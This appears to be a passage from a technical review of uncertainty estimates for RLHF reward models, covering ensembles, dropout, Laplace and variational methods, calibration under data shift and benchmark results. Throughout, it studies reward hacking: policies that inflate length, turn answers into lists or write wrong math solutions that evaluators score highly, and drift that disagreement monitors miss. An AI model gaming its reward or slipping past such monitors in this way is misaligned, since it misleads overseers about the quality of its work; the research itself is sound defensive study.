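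LoRA ensembles avoid that restriction because each member has its own adapters and so computes its own features. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained five members on a 7-billion-parameter model while adjusting 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

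Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, usually to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the model scores answers, and treats each random mask as a member of an ensemble. *RewardUQ* applied 20 masks just before the output layer of a language model trained directly on comparisons. Such a model has an implicit reward of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt.

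| Method | What the developer trains | What differs between members | Cost of scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K complete models | All weights, and sometimes the data | K full passes |
| Separate heads | K small heads | Head weights | One full pass and K small ones |
| LoRA ensemble | K sets of adapters | Adapters and heads | K full passes, with one stored copy of the base model |
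| Monte Carlo dropout | One model | Random mask | One full pass and K passes through the layers after the mask |

All four give noisy error bars when K is small. Hahami and colleagues give √(2/(K−1)) as the relative error of a variance estimated from K normally distributed scores, which is 71% for five members and 32% for 20. With five members, the estimated standard deviation will fall between 0.42 and 1.54 times its true value 90% of the time. Averaging over a batch of answers helps less than it would if different members scored each answer. If five heads happen to start with similar weights on some unfamiliar style, the estimated uncertainty will be too low for every answer in that style.

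### What has to vary

The worked example from the Laplace section shows why the source of variation matters. There, no training comparison differed in style, and the Laplace approximation gave a good answer's lead a standard deviation of 0.22 in the familiar style and 2.0 in the unseen one. Here are the approximate results for a large number of linear heads trained on the same data with λ = 1, and for dropout on one such head:

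| Source of variation | SD of the lead, familiar style | SD of the lead, unseen style |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped data, weight decay towards zero | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random starting weights, decay towards each head's own start | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Bootstrapped data and decay towards each head's own start | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% of features removed | 0.32 | 0.32 |

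Ordinary weight decay removes the disagreement between heads on an unseen style. The training data provide no gradient for the style weight, so the decay pulls it to zero in every head. Bootstrapping cannot restore the disagreement, because the resampled datasets don't contain the unseen style either. It captures only the uncertainty from label noise.

*RewardUQ* instead penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, so the heads keep their initial differences where the data are uninformative. The scale of those differences plays the role of the prior precision λ and is just as hard to check on familiar data. Combining this penalty with bootstrapping gives the Laplace result.

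Dropout fails here for a different reason. Removing a feature changes the score in proportion to the feature's weight, and the weight on the unseen style is zero. The spread measures how much the score relies on individual features, which may differ from how much evidence supports them. Dropout deeper in a network has more complicated effects, but Eisenstein and colleagues warn that it may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

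Deep networks have an advantage over this example because their loss has many minima, so different seeds can lead to different solutions even without a special penalty. Experiments are needed to determine how different those solutions are.

### Variational reward models

Variational inference learns a distribution directly instead of collecting samples. The developer picks a convenient family of distributions and trains its parameters to fit the annotators' choices, with a penalty for moving away from the prior.

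*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from non-negative factors. The network outputs a distribution over how strongly each factor is present in an answer, and a second learned distribution covers the weights shared by all answers. The priors push most factors towards zero to discourage the model from rewarding incidental features. After training on 40,000 comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in 74.2% of held-out comparisons from the same source, against 69.9% for an ordinary ensemble and 68.8% for a single model. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

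These improvements in the score do not establish that the distribution widens on unfamiliar answers. Only the shared weights have a posterior in the sense used so far. The network computes the width of each answer's factor distribution, so on an unfamiliar answer that width is an extrapolation, just as the score is.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place a distribution on the preference probability rather than on the model's weights. Their model takes a few example comparisons along with the pair to be judged, and outputs a probability and a concentration, which is higher when the distribution around that probability is narrower. They prove that, for any given number of examples, a single concentration minimizes the loss. With a uniform prior and their penalty weight set to 1, this optimal concentration is 3 for one example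 and 18 for sixteen. It is the same whether the pair resembles thousands of training comparisons or none. The concentration can therefore reflect the number of examples in the prompt, but the loss does not train it to fall when a policy leaves the region of competence.

### When the members make the same mistake

Even a large and varied ensemble can miss errors that its members share. Suppose that each member's error in a lead has variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. We can split each error into a common part with variance ρs² and an individual part with variance (1−ρ)s². The common part shifts every member's lead by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract the ensemble's mean. This leaves

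expected disagreement: E[u²] = (1−ρ)s²

error variance of the ensemble's mean: s²(ρ + (1−ρ)/K).

With s = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the expected disagreement is a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. The error of the five-member mean has a standard deviation of 0.96, three times as large. More members would not help much, since even with infinitely many the standard deviation of the error would be 0.95.

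The table shows how this affects a nominal 90% interval that extends 1.645 standard deviations of disagreement either side of the mean. The calculation assumes five members, normally distributed errors and a disagreement equal to its expected value.

| ρ | Disagreement (SD) | Error of the mean (SD) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 41% |
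| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 13% |

Drift can change ρ as well as s², so a developer can't rely on measuring ρ once against gold rewards and widening all the error bars to match. For example, if s² rises from 1 to 10 while ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the expected disagreement stays at 0.5. A disagreement monitor would show no change, even though the error variance of each member had grown tenfold.

Optimization makes such a change more likely. A policy trained on the ensemble's mean gains from whatever errors averaging doesn't remove, and those are mostly shared. Even at ρ = 0.5, the shared part accounts for 83% of the error variance in a five-member mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement is informative about errors specific to one judge but not about errors shared by all. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly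 averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. In the formula above, adding members reduces only the individual part of the error.

### How strongly do real members' errors overlap?

In an early test, Gleave and Irving trained bootstrapped ensembles of reward models to judge summaries. They first trained a single reward model on a full set of human comparisons and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared each ensemble's variance with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to only 0.36 with 42. The ensembles' average probabilities were still well calibrated against human labels.

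A correlation of 0.36 is not as bad as it sounds. Even perfect error bars would not give a correlation of 1, since an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. But when the pair used the variance to choose which comparisons people should label, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They suggested that thousands of members might give adequate error bars. That seems doubtful if the error bars are poor because the members share errors, since adding members reduces only the sampling error of the variance, which is already down to 22% with 42 members.

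Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task. On familiar comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

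The differences appeared when these models were used to select the best of 64 summaries. Two models selected the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not. The selected summaries gained an average of 2.21 points when scored by the model that selected them, 1.96 when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Scoring with models that shared a pretrained model therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as scoring with models that did not.

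The diversity also improved results. The team built ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter members, used their mean score for best-of-n sampling, and measured how often the selected answer beat an ordinary one:

| Reward | Summaries, n = 64 | Assistant answers, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretrained model | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

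The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the members' errors. Judgments from PaLM 2, a separately trained language model, also favored the ensembles over single models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on assistant answers.

Even different pretraining runs did not make the errors independent. After reinforcement learning, the team identified five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

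- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half for the policy trained on the ensemble and for those trained on three of its five members.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
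- They also left out numbers, and with them many of the specifics.

The preferred forum summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The ensemble members had all learned this small preference for length, and they extrapolated it in the same direction when the policy exaggerated the difference.

### Forcing members to differ

Most developers can't pretrain several language models, so Zhai and colleagues tried to make the members of a LoRA ensemble differ. They stacked one of the two thin matrices from each member's adapter into a single large matrix. They then added a training term that rewards a high ratio of this matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If two members each contribute one row of unit length, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

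They trained a policy to summarize forum posts and tracked the ensemble's uncertainty as the policy moved away from its starting point. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose steeply until the KL divergence reached about 50. This made it hard to tell good summaries from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose more gradually throughout. The policy still overoptimized when it trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score, so the added diversity alone did not correct the reward.

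The size of these error bars is hard to interpret. The ranking loss applies to the members' average score, so it doesn't limit differences that cancel out in the average. Members with different weights may also still give similar scores to the answers a policy will find. The paper reports calibration errors of about 0.5 for all its reward models, with accuracies around 70%. Under the usual definition, a model that always predicted 50% would have a calibration error of only 0.2, so the reported values probably reflect how the team rescaled and binned the scores.

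*POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of policies rather than reward models, made the members more diverse by raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 and by bootstrapping. Gleave and Irving had found no significant benefit from bootstrapping in their own ensembles.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) went further and combined language models from four different developers. The policy learned to solve grade-school math problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that the four evaluators assigned to "Yes" when asked about its solution. One evaluator was the model being trained, and the other three stayed fixed. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even though the solutions were wrong, so an alarm based on disagreement would probably have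 missed many of these errors.

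## What happens to calibration when the data shift

Most research on calibration under shift uses classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of labels. A reward model does much the same when it compares two answers, so results for classifiers are a reasonable first guess for reward models. But in these tests researchers choose the shift in advance, whereas a policy in training searches for answers that the reward model overrates, which probably makes error bars less reliable.

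A classifier usually makes more mistakes on shifted data. It stays calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses, falls as much as its accuracy does. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, average confidence should drop to 60% too.

### Calibration under graded corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early, large comparison of uncertainty methods on increasingly shifted data. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet), newsgroup posts, and 37 million records of online adverts. They shifted the photographs by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, which made 80 versions of each photograph test set. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across those 80 versions.

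| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
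| Variational inference on the last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger, but most slowly for ensembles. Five members gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

The last two rows are discouraging for anyone who wants error bars that take little compute. On CIFAR-10, these methods did about as badly as the plain network, and on newsgroup posts they did worse, making more high-confidence mistakes on unfamiliar text. Ovadia and colleagues did not test the Laplace approximation, but a last-layer Laplace posterior relies on the same frozen features.

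The ranking of methods also varied between datasets. Variational inference on the whole network was the most robust method on MNIST, but the team found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. On the advert data, which they shifted by replacing categories with random ones, dropout had the lowest median ECE (0.085), and the ensemble (0.100) was no better than a single network (0.097).

All these figures describe the average of the members' probabilities. They are not a direct test of the disagreement between members, which a drift monitor would use.

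### Why temperature scaling does not carry over

Temperature scaling fits a constant on familiar data, and that constant stays the same when the data shift. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores its chosen label 4 points above the other on every input. Its confidence is 98%, but it is right only 88% of the time on familiar data. A temperature of 2 halves the lead and lowers the confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. If a shift then cuts accuracy to 65% while the leads stay at 4, the scaled confidence is still 88%. Scaling still removes the original 10 percentage points of overconfidence, but not the 23 that the shift added.

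With two labels, temperature scaling divides the gap between their scores by the same constant for every input, so the inputs stay in the same order of confidence. It therefore cannot improve the AUROC for detecting wrong verdicts, on familiar or unfamiliar data.

Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse, as it did on the adverts, where it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. This could happen if the network were slightly underconfident on familiar data. The fitted constant would then sharpen its predictions, making them more overconfident once accuracy fell.

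### What a posterior guarantees far from the data

There is a theoretical reason to expect more from a posterior over weights. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks are made of linear pieces. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one piece, where the score keeps growing linearly. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that confidence then almost always approaches 100%, however strange the input.

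Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights prevents this. If the lead of one label over the other has mean m and standard deviation s, the average probability is approximately

sigmoid(m / √(1 + (π/8)s²)).

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to the input, so their ratio settles down and confidence levels off. The limit is at most

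sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)v)),

where μ is the mean of the last-layer weights and v is their variance in the direction that the data constrain most tightly. The proof assumes two labels, a fixed ReLU network beneath the last layer, and an input that grows without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers.

This guarantee can be very weak. In the earlier example, where a reward model learned from 100 comparisons that longer answers are better, the weight on length was 0.95 and its variance was 0.048. The limit is then 99.9%, so the model could still be almost certain that an absurdly long answer is better. More comparisons would reduce the variance and push the limit closer to 100%.

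A wider prior lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. To balance these effects, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance using both validation images and images of random noise. They then tested networks on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100. For a pair of easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on this noise was 98.9% for an ordinary network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation also lowered confidence on real test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The noise test favoured the Laplace approximation because its prior had been tuned on noise.

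The gains were much smaller on realistic images. When a ten-class CIFAR-10 network had to distinguish its own test images from photographs of house numbers, the last-layer Laplace approximation raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. With ten classes of digits, a case the theorem does not cover, the last-layer approximation failed even on the scaled noise. Its mean confidence was 99.9% and its AUROC was 0.096, far below chance. A Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all the layers reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the same noise test.

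Extreme magnitudes also poorly describe how a policy drifts. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, and transformers rescale their hidden vectors before the output layer, which limits how large an answer's features can get. An answer is more likely to be unfamiliar because it has a new feature or combines old ones in a new way.

### How an unconstrained weight can spoil a prediction

A more accurate posterior often improves predictions on familiar data, but it can worsen them when the data shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior far more accurately than Laplace or dropout but requires too much computation for all but small networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, averaging the sampled networks' predictions was more than five percentage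 points more accurate than using a single trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

This happens because the training data leave some weights unconstrained. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, which is stored as zero. Like the weight on the unseen style in the earlier example, the weights attached to these pixels keep their prior spread in the posterior, while ordinary training with weight decay sets them to zero. If noise then makes the corner pixels nonzero, the single network multiplies that noise by zero, while each posterior sample multiplies it by random weights and passes the result on.

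A tiny classifier with two inputs and one hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ + w·x₂), shows the effect. Its score for "yes" is 2h − 1, and all weights except w are fixed. Every training example has x₂ = 0, so w keeps its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before the shift, an input with x₁ = 0 has a score of −1, which means a 27% chance of "yes". The shift changes x₂ from 0 to 5 without changing the correct label.

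| Prediction | Chance of "yes" before the shift | Chance of "yes" after the shift | SD of the score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network, w = 0 | 27% | 27% | none |
| Average over the posterior | 27% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Average over the posterior, without the max(0, ·) | 27% | 46% | 10 |

In half the posterior samples, w is negative, so the hidden unit outputs 0 and the score remains −1. In the other half, the score is 10w − 1, which is usually large and positive. No equally large negative scores balance these, so the average probability crosses 50% and the prediction flips. Without the max(0, ·), the model would be linear in w, so positive and negative errors would cancel and the prediction would move towards 50% without crossing it.

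Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any direction along which the training inputs are constant, even if no single pixel is constant. They also explain that ensembles resist this because each member is an ordinary trained network with its unused weights close to zero. The ensemble's average therefore ignores the new input too.

That resistance is a drawback for a drift warning, though, because the ensemble in this example would have no spread after the shift, just as the heads with ordinary weight decay had none on an unseen style. The posterior's average is bad, but the posterior works well as an alarm because the standard deviation of its score rises from 0 to 5.8.

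Izmailov and colleagues propose a remedy that involves the same trade-off. Their prior gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This improved accuracy on most of their shifted test sets, but it would also shrink the error bar in those directions. A developer who wants both the accuracy and the wider error bar can take the score from the single trained model and use the posterior only for the error bar, as the linearized Laplace approximation already does.

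### When even the exact posterior gives no warning

The tiny classifier raised an alarm because its prior allowed many values of w. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that Bayesian inference does not guarantee that the functions consistent with the training data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, which differ everywhere. Once data from one region show which function is correct, no uncertainty remains anywhere, including in regions without data. Whether uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which functions the prior allows. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights together determine this.

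To rule out poor approximation as the cause, they studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference on regression problems. These networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, models defined by a kernel that sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are related. If the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, the variance starts at the same value everywhere and falls near the training points, which is what a drift monitor needs. The kernel of a ReLU network lacks this property. In a test on pairs of digits, one picture of clothing had a much lower standard deviation than one of the ordinary test digits. They picked the two images as extreme cases, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, only that exact inference doesn't prevent it.

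There may also be a conflict between generalizing well and giving warnings. On data with a repeating pattern, a prior that assumed repetition had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the distance-based kernel. The repeating prior also kept uncertainty low far outside the data, which is right only if the pattern continues there. Similarly, a reward model that applies what it learned about good answers on one topic to other topics will have narrow error bars on new topics, including any where what it learned doesn't hold.

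D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. Researchers usually check whether uncertainty is high on a few unfamiliar datasets, but those cover very little of what a model might meet. Their test is closer to what a policy does if its reward penalizes uncertainty.

### Fine-tuned language models

Yang and colleagues (2023) tested Laplace-LoRA under data shift. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about elementary science, then tested it on two similar question sets (ARC) and on four academic and professional subjects. They chose the prior precision by marginal likelihood.

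| Test questions | Accuracy, single model | ECE, single model | ECE, ensemble of three | ECE, Laplace on output layer | ECE, Laplace on all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 79% | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.158 | 0.064 |
| ARC-Easy | 78% | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.062 |
| ARC-Challenge | 68% | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.088 |
| Health | 48% | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.179 |
| Computer science | 42% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 0.158 |
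| Engineering | 41% | 0.384 | 0.317 | 0.397 | 0.255 |
| Law | 37% | 0.352 | 0.327 | 0.336 | 0.247 |

(The paper's table of shifted results prints 0.247 for the ensemble on OpenBookQA, apparently copied from another dataset. The value here is from its main results.)

Laplace on all the adapters was the best calibrated in every row. The ensemble had done very well on photographs but helped only a little here. Its three members shared a pretrained model, so they may have been too similar. Laplace on the output layer also helped little, but this may not be a fair test, because its calibration on ordinary test data had depended heavily on how the team chose the prior precision.

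Even the best column shows large miscalibration on the harder subjects. If the miscalibration on law questions was all overconfidence, the single model had about 73% confidence and 37% accuracy, and Laplace lowered the confidence to about 62%, removing less than a third of the overconfidence.

More recent methods change the fine-tuning itself. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over the adapters during training instead of adding one afterwards. It took about 1.2 times the computation of ordinary LoRA and cut ECE by up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters.

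Good calibration does not always require a posterior. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that ECE reaches its minimum early in fine-tuning and then rises, while accuracy improves only slightly. Their method saves an early checkpoint and penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from that checkpoint's, with a second penalty based on the checkpoint's features. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy and measured ECE there and on three other sets of questions:

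| Method | ARC-Easy (familiar) | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.187 | 0.218 |
| IB-EDL | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| Early checkpoint as anchor | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.125 |

Label smoothing trains on softened labels, for example counting the correct option as 90% likely instead of 100%. It cut the ECE on familiar questions by two-fifths but did not lower it on ARC-Challenge, the same pattern as with temperature scaling. IB-EDL trains the model to output a measure of evidence along with its prediction. The early-checkpoint method did best overall, but its ECE was still seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on familiar questions.

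Xie and colleagues did not compare their method with Laplace or any other posterior over adapters, so these results don't show which approach is better. In separate tests on images, their method raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar datasets by an average of only 1.3 percentage points, so a method can evidently improve calibration a lot while improving detection only slightly.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* compares posteriors with simpler methods on Qwen3 models. On familiar OpenBookQA questions, temperature scaling was competitive with two recent posterior methods at every model size. The paper also describes shifts between such question sets as a poor test, because the models know most of the answers from pretraining. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, for example, raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

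Researchers tested this by fine-tuning a model on questions about radiology images and adding noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the strongest noise, ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace and three other posterior methods were much less sure. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

That last result does not necessarily conflict with the evidence from photographs, because the test looked only at uncertainty on wrong answers. A method that is less confident about everything will do well on it, whether or not it distinguishes noisy images from clean ones. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that temperature scaling gave the highest uncertainty of any method on photographs of house numbers, even though its calibration broke down under strong corruption.

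Laplace-LoRA also gave inconsistent results across datasets in the benchmark, and it needed far more memory at prediction time than the other methods. (The 1–5% overhead that Yang and colleagues reported was for fine-tuning.) In a test where each method repeatedly chose ten more examples to label, Laplace was the only posterior method that did not improve the probabilities given to correct answers. The benchmark team suspect that the training sets were too small to estimate the curvature well.

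The other posterior methods helped most when training data were scarce. On Winogrande, their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared as the training set grew. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so more data covered them better. The methods may still help reward models, which often learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, because even a large dataset does not constrain a feature that it never contains.

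### Which shifts the methods detect

Shifts are easiest to detect when they change many features at once. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records of their first 48 hours. They left some groups of patients out of training and checked whether the models were more uncertain about them. Only newborns stood out, and they differed from the training patients in the largest share of features. A policy whose answers collapse into repetitive text makes a similarly broad change, so an error bar on the reward would have a fair chance of widening.

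Shifts that activate a single feature absent from training are detectable in principle, as the tiny classifier showed, if the network keeps the feature and the method leaves the feature's weight uncertain. In tests by Izmailov and colleagues, the Bayesian average coped best with rotated, stretched and shifted digits, which mostly preserve the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Noise and fog break those relationships and reduced accuracy much more. Those tests measured accuracy, but by the mechanism above, the shifts that reduce accuracy most should also widen the posterior most.

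Most methods do badly when a familiar feature takes an extreme value. A policy that keeps making its answers longer, as in the earlier length example, produces this kind of shift. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one feature of patients' records by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the factor grew, most models became more confident, and the AUROC for detecting the altered records fell well below chance. Dropout and ordinary ensembles both failed this way. An ensemble that anchored each member to its own random weights did not, which supports the similar penalty in *RewardUQ*. A variational network also avoided this failure but predicted deaths poorly. The study did not include the Laplace approximation.

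New combinations of familiar features are the hardest to detect. The models that Ulmer and colleagues tested failed to detect every group held out by ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, except the newborns. Even models of the input data, which had detected the extreme values, did poorly. These failures may not all matter, because the study measured whether a model detected a new group, not whether it made more mistakes on that group.

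Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes. Any prediction on the new classes had to be wrong, because none of the available labels applied. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained classifiers on at most 5,000 images of digits or photographs and found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from single networks. But a picture from another dataset usually differs from the training images in many ways at once, whereas a fluent, well-organized answer with a false claim in the middle may contain only features that the reward model has seen thousands of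 times.

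## Tests of reward-model uncertainty on unfamiliar and optimized answers

Researchers have also tested reward models directly. The easiest tests use fixed sets of unfamiliar answers. Harder tests use answers that a policy writes during training, or answers that an optimizer picked because the reward model scores them highly.

### Fixed sets of unfamiliar answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on one public reward model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took comparisons between English summaries and translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They had no posterior over the model's weights, so they measured its confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability of the summary it preferred.

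| What the team translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| Answers | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.198 |

(The accuracy of 65.69% given earlier for answers with random words is really the figure for translated answers.)

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. Accuracy was nearly seven points lower on the translated summaries than on the English ones, but if all the miscalibration was overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%.

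The team also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at gradually increasing rates. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. As they changed more, confidence caught up with the fall in accuracy, and calibration was better on heavily scrambled summaries than on ordinary ones. This improvement is partly an artefact. If both summaries are close to random words, neither is better, so a reward model that gives each a 50% chance is calibrated even without detecting that the text is unusual. The team also doubted that the original labels still applied at that point. The moderate changes matter more here, because a policy that stays fluent will probably produce answers similar enough to the training data to keep confidence high.

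LeVine and colleagues also adapted a detector from image classification that needs only the two scores:

−log(e^(r(x,y)) + e^(r(x,y′))).

A higher value is meant to indicate a less familiar pair. Its AUROC was 0.73 for detecting translated answers and 0.63 for translated prompts. But it would make a poor drift alarm because it falls whenever either score rises. A policy that learns to get higher scores would therefore look more familiar at every step, even if it gets them by exploiting the reward model's errors. The value also depends on where the zero point of each prompt's scores is set, which is arbitrary.

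### Comparing four kinds of error bar

*RewardUQ* tests four of the methods described earlier on the same data: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The team built them on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. These Skywork models are Qwen3 models that other developers had already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. To save computation, the team ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They reported results on the RewardBench benchmark, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

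Each method gives an answer a score and an uncertainty u, and the team turned these into an interval by adding and subtracting a multiple of u. They called a verdict confident if the intervals of the two answers did not overlap. A good method should be confident often when it is right and seldom when it is wrong. To rank methods, they combined the two rates into one score:

CT/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

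Here a is accuracy, CT is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. The constant 0.2 sets how much the score depends on accuracy as well as on confidence. It is a compromise, and it can give odd results. Take two reward models that are both right 80% of the time:

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
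|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Intervals of zero width | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

The first model has low confidence in half of its correct verdicts and four-fifths of its wrong ones, a difference that would be valuable for monitoring. The second model provides no such warning but ranks slightly higher.

The team also measured the calibration of the intervals, using an error that counts only violations, which are bins where the lower bound on a preference probability exceeds the observed frequency. An interval from 0% to 100% therefore has an error of zero, while an interval of zero width has an error equal to half the model's ordinary ECE. When choosing settings on validation data, the team required an ECE of at most 0.05 and an interval error of at most 0.01. A model with zero-width intervals and an ECE of 0.02 would meet both requirements.

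The methods were reasonably well calibrated on RewardBench. In a comparison of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 and an interval error below 0.01. Across the wider set of models, interval errors mostly stayed below 0.04, though the head ensemble's jumped on the 32-billion-parameter model.

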